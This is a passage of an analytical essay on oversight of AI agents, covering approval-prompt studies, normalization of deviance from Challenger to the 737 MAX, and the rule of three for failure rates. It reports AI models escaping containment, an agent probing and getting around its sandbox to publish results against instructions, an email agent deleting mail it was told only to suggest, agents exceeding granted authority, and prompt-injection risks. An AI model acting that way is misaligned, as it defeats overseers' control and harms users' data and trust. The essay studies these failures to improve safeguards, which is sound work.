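Better prompts seem to help, mostly by giving people more information. Hossain and colleagues gave different groups of volunteers progressively more information. Showing the exact details of the action reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps reduced them to 32.5%. A redesigned prompt, which connected the same facts as the log in a short statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, reduced them to 24.2%. This last improvement could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 points had a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction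 to a 3.8-point increase.

At a miss rate of 24.2%, about five of the 20 dangerous actions in the worked example would get through, which is within the range of uncertainty for auto mode. However, half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and the redesigned prompt might work less well when nearly all requests are harmless. The median decision with the redesigned prompt took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the conventional one. Reviewing 10,000 actions at that speed would take 92 hours, which few people would tolerate.

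Sandboxing makes the approval workload more manageable. Anthropic reports that it reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which would bring the 92 hours down to about 15. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval, and reading them would take less than seven hours. The work would still be tedious, but people could spread it over a long project.

Asking less often won't necessarily make people more careful, though. One group in Yan's experiment had an AI reviewer that approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the participant's instructions. People in this group approved 46.1% of those seven, slightly more than people who decided on all 18 actions themselves. Another group set rules in advance for whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never act when it came to spending money,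 sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the actions that exceeded their instructions. Yan stresses that this last group saw a different mix of prompts, which makes direct comparison difficult. A session of about 11 minutes is also too short to show how fewer prompts would affect approval fatigue over a month.

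The most effective fix in any of these studies was to write down the limits of the task. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating, for example, that the agent could delete only a particular user's items, the miss rate for the 132 actions with unstated rules fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product. The checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences in their instructions, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences fitted the tasks perfectly because Yang and colleagues took them from the test's answer key, whereas ordinary users would forget some limits and fail to foresee others. Switching to a more powerful model didn't reliably help.

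Another possibility is to keep both reviewers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks, because both learned from similar data. He also wants people to keep the authority to stop a system, and notes that current rules don't let organizations delegate accountability to a machine. How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two fail on the same cases:

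P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance.

The covariance is zero if their mistakes are unrelated and positive if they tend to miss the same things. Ghanem uses this to describe a flaw that one system introduces and another misses, but it applies equally well to a person and a classifier. He adds that a person who sees the machine's verdict first no longer judges independently of it.

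The tester study lets us estimate this for people who didn't see the verdict. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116. Both missed 110 of the same commands, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been unrelated, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people. The testers refused six of the commands auto mode missed, so adding their judgment would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

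## How do risky practices become routine in organizations, and does that account fit AI?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault its engineers had known about for years. In her account, people depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes the normal way of working, and the next departure starts from there. Her account fits some of the ways people use AI agents quite well. There is less evidence that it fits decisions inside AI companies, partly because outsiders rarely see how the companies make them.

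### Challenger's O-rings

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. NASA rated the O-rings "Criticality 1", its category for parts whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) recounts that engineers saw erosion on the primary O-rings in 14 of the 24 missions before the disaster, including nine of the last ten. In most of those nine, gas had also leaked. Engineers found erosion on secondary O-rings, the backups, as well.

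Engineers openly documented the O-ring damage and raised it several times. The Criticality 1 rating formally constrained launches, but NASA kept waiving the constraint because earlier missions had come back safely. Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, suggested treating the problem as closed, although the erosion was getting more frequent and more severe. After the disaster, a manager responsible for the boosters explained that people had accepted and even expected O-ring erosion, so it "was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

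An O-ring that erodes and still holds may have strength to spare, or the joint may not be working as designed. Each safe landing made the first explanation easier to believe but provided little evidence about severe cold. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about −1 °C, and engineers had too little data to know how the O-rings would perform below 12 °C. When Thiokol's engineers argued against launching, managers told them they would need evidence. Barkett and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof, because the engineers now had to show that the flight was unsafe, whereas NASA had once had to show that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

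Vaughan argued against what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly break safety rules because they expect to gain by it. The people who approved the launch were experienced, followed NASA's procedures, which included waivers, and sincerely thought the shuttle would be fine. If she is right, the presence of careful and well-meaning people at an AI company is not much evidence against drift, and suggesting that their standards are drifting is not an insult to them.

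Challenger counts as drift rather than justified updating on all three tests. NASA had no new evidence that eroded O-rings were safe in the cold, it came to accept the warning signs, and it did not restore the launch constraint as the damage got worse.

NASA grounded the fleet afterwards, but the same thing later happened with another part. Insulating foam had come off a shuttle's fuel tank on at least 30 missions before the 2003 Columbia disaster. Months before the disaster, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item". Then a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return to Earth. Sedlar and colleagues also cite a count of the anomalies that NASA staff reported, which fell before each disaster. The researchers who made the count thought staff had probably stopped reporting anomalies because they were used to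 them, not because they had fixed them. A fall in reported AI incidents could likewise mean either that there were fewer incidents or that people had stopped reporting them.

### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms identified in earlier research on organizational failure are at work in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

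Production pressure makes safety work look like a delay. In AI, it comes from competition among a handful of leading companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. There is little doubt that this pressure exists. Barkett and colleagues also claim that it has reversed the burden of proof inside AI companies, as it did at NASA, but their support for this is weak. Three of the four works they cite for it date from 2018 or earlier, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a mathematical model of an AI race. Such works can help predict how a company under pressure would behave, but they aren't evidence of how any company decided to launch a product in 2025.

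The launches are better evidence, and they are mixed. OpenAI's WebGPT team wanted stronger evidence of safety before more capable models got web access, yet the company released ChatGPT plugins without publishing results on how well the finished safeguards worked. Anthropic tested auto mode against human approval before making it the default, even though it had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

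False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues say AI companies do this with benchmark scores and deployment history, so that each generation of models released without a catastrophe raises the level of risk people accept from the next. Their most concrete example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which models under test escaped containment and broke into another company's live systems. The incident is good evidence that the danger was real, but it is evidence of false assurance only if OpenAI relied on its containment because nothing had escaped before. Barkett and colleagues don't show that it did.

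OpenAI's case for Auto-review fits the mechanism more closely, since it rested partly on growing use of the feature within the company. People at NASA could have made a similar argument about O-rings after twenty flights. But OpenAI's researchers also had results from tests designed to make the reviewer fail. Such tests provide better evidence than a mere absence of failures, at least for the kinds of failure tested.

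When an organization divides work among teams and passes information up a hierarchy, some of what people know about safety never reaches whoever makes the decision. This is called structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone deliberately withholding information. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators couldn't tell from contradictory instrument readings what was happening in the reactor. For years, staff had dealt with minor faults through informal workarounds that they didn't systematically report, so the people with the authority to fix the underlying problems often didn't hear of them.

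For AI companies, the main evidence of structural secrecy is that several safety researchers have resigned and publicly complained that products came first. They worked inside the companies, so their testimony deserves some weight, but it mostly describes a disagreement about priorities. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had been an executive there as well as head of alignment. If a company's leaders understand a concern and overrule it, the problem is production pressure rather than secrecy. Barkett and colleagues also suggest that red-team findings may be unable to change a launch, but the two 2022 papers they cite for this are about methods for red-teaming language models. OpenAI said it released plugins gradually because of red-team findings, so such findings have affected at least one launch.

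The pattern among people who use agents is closer to Three Mile Island. A developer who gets tired of approval prompts can work around them by allowing every command that begins with "python", and the person who writes the company's security policy may never find out. In Illumio's survey, about half of the organizations could not see and audit every action their agents took.

### The 737 MAX and independent oversight

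Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to explain what happens when an overseer gets too close to the company it oversees. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing decided to modify its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. The new version's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down.

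At first MCAS was a minor system that would act only in the rare cases when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off. Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor data caused MCAS to push an airliner's nose down repeatedly. The pilots couldn't override it, and both aircraft crashed.

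The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such problems, but Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives did much of the safety analysis. Some FAA engineers objected to how the certification was being done, and according to a congressional investigation their managers overrode them. Boeing and the FAA had worked together successfully for decades, and by then the FAA trusted Boeing when it should have checked the work itself.

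This case resembles AI in two ways. First, MCAS started as a small system with a narrow job, and its powers expanded through changes that each looked acceptable. An AI agent can go the same way, from suggesting text to holding credentials for a live database. Second, AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues emphasize this second resemblance. Of the four mechanisms, it has the firmest evidence in AI, since anyone can read the policies and see who enforces them.

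"Erosion" is a slightly odd word for this, though, because the FAA was once more independent of Boeing, while AI companies have never had a comparable regulator. Barkett and colleagues think the problem is getting worse anyway, because people learn to evaluate advanced AI mainly by building it, so each year the companies know more than anyone who might check their work. Outside firms do test some products, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after Apollo Research attacked it in testing. But Apollo could not have tested an unreleased system this way without the company's help. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't depend on a developer for access or money and who can publish whatever they find.

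Even strong evidence for all four mechanisms would show only that AI companies have the conditions in which standards tend to drift. A company can be under pressure, badly informed and poorly supervised, yet still make a particular decision for good reasons.

### Do people overlook gradual change?

One explanation for drift is that people will accept a large change in small steps when they would reject it all at once. The experiment that seemed to show this most directly has not held up.

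Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount, which was always about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14, while the other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Both groups then judged identical estimates for the last six rounds.

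Of the 76 participants in this first study, those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of the inflated estimates, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. Approving one earned 56 cents, while the risk of a $5 penalty from a random check cost 50 cents on average, so approving was slightly profitable even for someone who knew the estimate was false. But both groups faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. In a second study, with 74 people, the approval rates were 43% and 12% over two rounds. Participants then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The slow rise may have changed how much money they thought a $10 jar held.

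In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims", after taking part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper that did not confirm the original results. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

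Related experiments have had conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which people whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew ended up cheating at twice the rate of those in the other conditions. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they got the chance straight away than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. These experiments also measured people's own dishonesty, not their failure to notice a change in someone else's behavior.

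The idea that AI autonomy went unchallenged because it grew in small steps is plausible but has little experimental support. The penny-jar result would have been directly relevant to people who approve an agent's requests as the requests slowly become riskier, but it did not hold up. The idea also doesn't fit some cases. People who connected OpenClaw to their email, files and chat accounts knowingly took a very large step at once.

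### Near misses

There is better evidence that people learn the wrong lesson from near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In the study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. Even the NASA participants apparently judged the manager by the outcome.

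Dillon and Tinsley studied whether near misses affect people's later decisions. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely a failure was.

A survey could help separate drift from justified updating by asking developers, as they gain experience with an agent, how likely they think an accident is and how comfortable they feel skipping the approval prompt. Developers who have learned from experience that the agent is safer than they thought should give a lower probability of an accident. If their estimate hasn't changed but they now feel comfortable skipping the prompt, they have not learned anything about the agent. Their answers would be better evidence of why they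 turn on auto-approve than usage figures are.

Applying the result to AI takes some care, because not every harmless mistake is a near miss in this sense. If an agent tries to delete a production database and the classifier blocks it, the safeguard has worked, and people have some reason to trust it more. If the agent deletes the database and the company recovers only because an engineer happened to copy it the day before, the company was lucky. The team may remember both incidents as having turned out fine. Dillon and Tinsley also studied the effect in an experiment, and nobody knows how large it is among engineers who run live systems.

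People can take bigger risks after a run of success even when they know it was luck. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* reports experiments in which participants predicted coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. They could take 25 cents for certain, or choose a higher target for more money, up to $8 for five correct predictions. The best choice on average was to bet on at least three, however well someone had done before. Yet in the three experiments with real bets of this kind, people who had guessed well earlier took bigger risks. An AI agent's record, unlike a run of lucky guesses, gives some information about its future performance, so trusting the agent more after a good record isn't always a mistake. Given these results, though, people would probably trust it more even if that were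 a mistake.

### The attack that hasn't come

In December 2025 Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection. He argued that companies selling AI products treat language model output as reliable and predictable, even though models don't consistently follow their instructions, especially when an attacker has planted others. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies let the output trigger more consequential actions, stop checking it and mistake the lack of successful attacks for security.

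The argument is stronger for attacks than for ordinary accidents because attackers choose their targets, whereas cold weather can destroy a shuttle regardless of its value. Few criminals had a reason to write prompt injections when few agents had access to anything valuable. As people connect agents to bank accounts and company databases, the reward for a successful attack grows, and attacks may start even if the agents don't change. A year without successful attacks may therefore reflect attackers' lack of interest more than the agents' defenses. This problem is separate from how much any accident-free record can prove.

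Willison had worried about the same thing for some time. Responding to Rehberger's essay, he asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-making economic harm. If people wait for such a case, they will be ignoring warning signs, because researchers' successful demonstrations are warning signs too.

Rehberger argued from cases and analogy, and he didn't measure how often companies reason this way. The makers of the main coding agents have since published some better evidence. OpenAI tested Auto-review against three categories of prompt injection, and Anthropic commissioned hundreds of attempted attacks on auto mode. Those attacks may have been less inventive than a determined criminal's, but the companies did not simply assume that a lack of reported trouble meant their products were safe. Rehberger's criticism applies better to customers who give an agent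 access to all their systems because the previous agent caused no trouble.

### Were the historical cases a fair sample?

Barkett and colleagues picked Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them exceptionally well. Investigators did so because all three ended in disaster. Suppose 400 organizations are under pressure and have got used to some warning sign, and three of them have a disaster. Someone who studies only those three will find the pattern every time and may conclude that it leads to catastrophe, although the other 397 had none. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Even a small chance of failure may be far too high if the possible accident is bad enough.

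Hindsight makes the selection bias worse. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article about drift in healthcare, notes that people always seem to find early warning signs after a major accident. They would probably also find such signs at organizations that never had an accident, if they looked.

The review by Sedlar and colleagues answers this objection less well than it appears to. It covers 33 studies from industries including healthcare, oil and gas, aviation, rail and nuclear power, and Barkett and colleagues cite it as finding consistent evidence of the process in every sector. But 13 of the studies are purely conceptual, and many of the rest examine accidents or malpractice claims. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal tool to assess the studies' quality, because most of this literature is conceptual. They also searched for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance"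 or a close variant and dropped those that didn't discuss it, so they would probably miss an industry in which the idea had proved useless.

The most informative studies for AI are the few that looked at ordinary work. Experienced pilots said in interviews that they had become used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. Train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital interview study outside the review, quotes a clinician who at first found a new hospital's process for obtaining blood for transfusions oddly loose compared with other places. After a while, the clinician said, you just accept it. In all these cases people got used to a looser practice without a disaster to draw researchers' attention, and the pilots in particular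 resemble the experienced Claude Code users who auto-approve more. Pilots also get better at flying in bad weather, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra risk was justified.

Several studies in the review also found or argued that people given new protective equipment feel the problem is solved and then cut corners elsewhere to work faster. An AI reviewer or a better sandbox could have the same effect. If developers respond to auto mode by giving agents access to production systems they would previously have kept separate, they may lose some of the safety the classifier added.

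### What would AI be deviating from?

NASA had a written category for the O-rings and a launch constraint that it had to waive to fly. There was never a comparable agreed rule about giving AI internet access or letting it run code. Barkett and colleagues count the lack of a standard as a reason to expect drift. But it also makes the claim of deviance harder to test, because it isn't clear what would count as a departure, and a critic can always pick a stricter starting point.

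The makers' own warnings are the best substitute. Anthropic advises against using bypassPermissions outside isolated environments, yet by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in that mode. Some of them surely ran in isolated environments, but nobody has published how many. The rest repeatedly departed from a written safety instruction, mostly without consequences, which is almost exactly what Vaughan described. In this case, though, the users are deviating while the company still advises against it.

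Barkett and colleagues also admit that AI's warning signs are harder to interpret than NASA's. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but it is often unclear whether an AI's odd action is a dangerous anomaly or just how the system normally behaves. This makes it easier for people to explain away an incident and for critics to see danger in something trivial.

Another difference is that AI companies discuss their risks in public. They employ large safety teams, publish unflattering test results and give settings names that begin with "dangerously". Barkett and colleagues grant that the field is much more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, but they argue that awareness doesn't help if the organization's structure stays the same. They concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. The Challenger case gives their argument some support,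 since NASA had recorded the O-ring problem and its engineers had discussed it for years. Discussing a risk can itself become routine. But openness lets outsiders object before an accident, and hardly anyone outside NASA could do that about the O-rings.

AI agents also produce evidence much faster than shuttles did. NASA had flown 24 missions in five years, whereas coding agents take enormous numbers of actions every day and make many small, recoverable mistakes. A company can also tighten a default with a software update instead of a hardware redesign. These differences should make it easier to learn from experience, if someone records and studies the mistakes.

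### The same evidence fits learning

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their argument. The resignations of safety researchers, the revisions to companies' safety policies and the gap between test results and real behavior all fit normalization of deviance, but they fit equally well with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions. The full evidence for drift, they write, exists only after the failure it predicts. They propose one partial way to tell the two explanations apart, which is to check whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves.

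Drift and learning can begin in the same way. Sedlar and colleagues describe a theory in which organizations that handle dangerous technology start out very cautious. Because accidents are rare, attention turns to precautions that don't seem worthwhile, and in the theory managers keep removing them until something fails badly. But some precautions are unnecessary, and an organization that never removed any would waste effort it could put into better ones. Replacing prompts that people approved by reflex could be either drift or learning.

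The most useful recommendation from Barkett and colleagues is therefore to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of deployment. Iterative deployment can itself become a form of drift if the company moves to the next stage by default and stops only when someone proves there is a problem, as Thiokol's engineers were expected to do the night before the Challenger launch. Barkett and colleagues would also give the power to halt to people who don't answer to whoever wants to ship, and set enforceable conditions for going back. Anthropic's 2024 release of computer use, for instance, came with no stated condition for withdrawing it.

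## How much safety does a record without disaster show?

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew. Even if every launch had been alike, that record could not have ruled out a disaster on roughly one flight in eight. This figure comes from a simple statistical rule that also applies to AI agents, and people who are falsely reassured by past success have usually not done this calculation. A safe record is still evidence, because people who have used a system for a long time without trouble know more about it than anyone did at the start. The case for relaxing restrictions rests on that knowledge.

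### The case for learning from use

People often set early restrictions without knowing how large the risks are. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model because it worried about malicious uses. OpenAI's March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this caution to the company's belief at the time that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, the weak systems of the day would teach people little about the dangerous one, and the only way to practice was to treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it deploys them iteratively so that people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

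Real-world use also provides evidence that laboratory tests can't, because those tests cover only failures somebody has thought of. In an earlier statement on lessons from its API, which opened in 2020, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

A better example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model built to work unattended for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one case it got around its sandbox and published results that its user had told it to post only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it, since a harmful sequence may consist of steps that each look harmless. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations,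 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

As OpenAI describes it, this episode passes all three tests for justified updating. The company acted on the warning signs, restored a restriction, and gathered new evidence before relaxing it again. It could do so because few people were using the model and somebody was watching them.

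Ignoring evidence that a system is safe can also cause harm. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page where the driverless-taxi company publishes its crash data, cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Human sign-off can be a similar case. Anthropic's paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. A company whose employees are about as attentive as those testers would make itself less safe by insisting on human sign-off, even though it looks more cautious.

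So justified updating can happen without carelessness or greed, but only if progress is gradual enough for people to learn about future systems from current ones. OpenAI calls the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn, while people who expected a jump saw a setback for safety. OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

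Its account of GPT-2 is open to dispute as well. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over the nine months after February 2019, which looks a good deal like iterative deployment, so the early caution and the later philosophy may be less opposed than the statement makes them seem. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't make the caution a mistake, because nobody knew it at the time and waiting a few months did little harm.

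### The rule of three

Suppose each session with an agent has the same small probability p of ending in a serious failure, and that a failure in one session doesn't make a failure in another more or less likely. The probability of getting through n sessions without any failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

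(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system runs n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n runs without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

A company that has seen 30,000 sessions without a serious failure can therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, only rates above 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If customers then run a million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 serious failures a day.

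The bound is a worst case and not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, and it may even be zero. The trouble is that a clean record of 30,000 sessions looks the same under very different rates:

| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 clean sessions | Failures a day at a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% | 33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 1 |

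One person's experience shows much less. A developer who stops checking commands after five hundred uneventful ones can rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 167 commands. Someone who has run 750 Claude Code sessions without a disaster can rule out only a rate above 1 in 250 sessions, and few people would knowingly accept a 1 in 250 chance of losing a database in each session. Any good reason they have to trust the agent must come mostly from other sources, such as published tests, other people's experience or an understanding of what the sandbox blocks.

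The company that makes the agent could set a much tighter bound. At a million sessions a day, it could collect three million in three days, and if all of them were clean, the bound on the failure rate would fall to 1 in a million. This is an advantage of iterative deployment over private judgment. But the company has to look for failures, and over that many sessions it will probably find some. It would then no longer have a clean record and would need to estimate the failure rate.

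The rule also shows what releasing a system in stages can and can't do. After n clean sessions, the rate may be as high as 3/n. If the next stage is k times as large, it has k × n sessions, and the number of failures to allow for is

(3/n) × (k × n) = 3k.

A company that expands tenfold after each stage without a failure should be prepared for up to about 30 failures in the next stage, however large the previous one was. Expanding in stages keeps failures down to a few dozen when there might have been thousands. Whether a few dozen is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does.

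### When does a clean record carry over?

The rule of three describes the sessions that people have already run. It applies to next month's sessions only if the agent is the same system with the same permissions, doing similar tasks, nobody is adapting attacks to it, and people notice failures when they happen. Agents meet all of these conditions poorly.

An agent consists of a model and the software that runs it, and both change every few months. PocketOS's agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and by October Anthropic offered Opus 5.5. The software matters even when the model stays the same. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within the authority their users give them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two of the three software packages and in 18.9% with the third.

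A new model can also make an old record misleading. OpenAI's earlier models stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them, but the long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. The sandbox had a good record before that partly because earlier models hadn't persisted in trying to get out.

The old record still has some value, because successive models from one company have a lot in common, but a sensible company would give it less weight. Insurers call this credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. Nobody has worked out how much a year with one AI model should count towards trust in the next.

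Developers change an agent's permissions deliberately, and they usually collect a good record to justify granting more. That is sensible if the new permission is similar to the last one. But when a developer gives an agent credentials for a live database because it did well in a project folder, there are no earlier sessions with that permission, so the rule of three gives no upper bound on the risk of disaster.

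A task can change without anyone deciding to change it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an incident involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Her OpenClaw agent had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox, which was much bigger, and told it to suggest what to delete but do nothing until she agreed. The agent apparently lost that instruction while condensing the mail to fit into its working memory, and it started deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The permission looked the same in both cases, and she probably thought the task was the same too. But the amount of mail had changed, and no number of sessions with a small inbox would have revealed the problem.

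The rule of three treats each session as a random draw, so it fails more fundamentally when someone is attacking the agent. If one message in a million can make an agent send out its user's files, ordinary users will almost never come across it, but an attacker can search for it and send it to everyone. In tests Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. By the rule of three, up to 0.4% of such attacks could still work, and a criminal can easily send a thousand emails. That bound doesn't cover attacks the testers didn't think of.

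Attacks also make failures happen in clusters. Millions of sessions share a model, so a newly discovered trick, or a bad update, can affect thousands of them in one day. A company that had averaged one failure a week could have a thousand in an afternoon. Similar sessions also tend to succeed or fail together, so 30,000 sessions by one team on the same three projects are much weaker evidence of safety than 30,000 by unrelated users.

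Then there are the failures that nobody notices. If people notice only a share d of them, a record with no known failures gives

p ≈ 3 / (d × n).

If people notice only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after 30,000 apparently clean sessions rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. At a million sessions a day, that would mean up to 1,000 failures a day. People may well notice only a small share of agents' failures. In Illumio's survey, only 49% of organizations said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

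Many failures break nothing, which makes them harder to notice than a deleted database. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,207 runs with 13 models and no attacker, and uses "drift" to mean an agent exceeding its authority during a task. In one test, a user asked an agent running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. The most common problem across the study was that agents collected more data than they needed early in the task. An office worker whose agent does this will get the right answer and see nothing wrong.

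### Rare failures that cost a great deal

Someone deciding whether to grant a permission needs to know both the failure rate and how much harm a failure would do. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm per session.

Take a company that has run 30,000 clean sessions, each of which saves it $5 of an employee's time. If the worst thing the agent could do is destroy a day's work worth $2,000, the expected loss is at most

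$2,000 × 1/10,000 = $0.20 a session,

and the company can stop worrying. Now suppose the agent can reach the live systems, where a failure could cost $5 million. The same clean record allows an expected loss of up to $500 a session, a hundred times what the agent saves. To get this below $5, the company would need three million clean sessions. It may never run that many.

In the second case, the company's experience can't settle whether the agent is worth the risk. The true rate might be one in a billion, but it would be strange to relax a safeguard on the basis of that experience.

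An AI company sees failures as a rate across all its customers, but even a favorable average may not help a small firm that has one accident. A large company that loses $5 million once in a million sessions can pay for it out of the savings, while a startup may close the first time it happens.

The company could more easily reduce the loss from a failure than prove that failures are rare. If separate backups cut the $5 million loss to $2,000, the 30,000 sessions are enough again. A backup that takes an afternoon to set up can do more for this company than millions of further sessions without an accident. Backups wouldn't help against a leak, because nobody can take back data that a stranger has copied. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results, OpenAI withdrew them quickly, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work.

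Iterative deployment also works only when people can survive the early failures and learn from them. A company can't rely on deployment for evidence about a failure that would be catastrophic the first time. OpenAI accepts this in principle. It says in its statement that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and that it might then restrict those models to secure settings or trusted users, or release only the tools a model develops.

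### Self-driving cars

People have had a similar argument about driverless cars. Removing the human driver resembles removing human sign-off, since in both cases a person who could have stepped in no longer does. The data on cars are better, because the distance driven is measurable and people have counted crashes per mile for decades.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which raises the required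 mileage a great deal.

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

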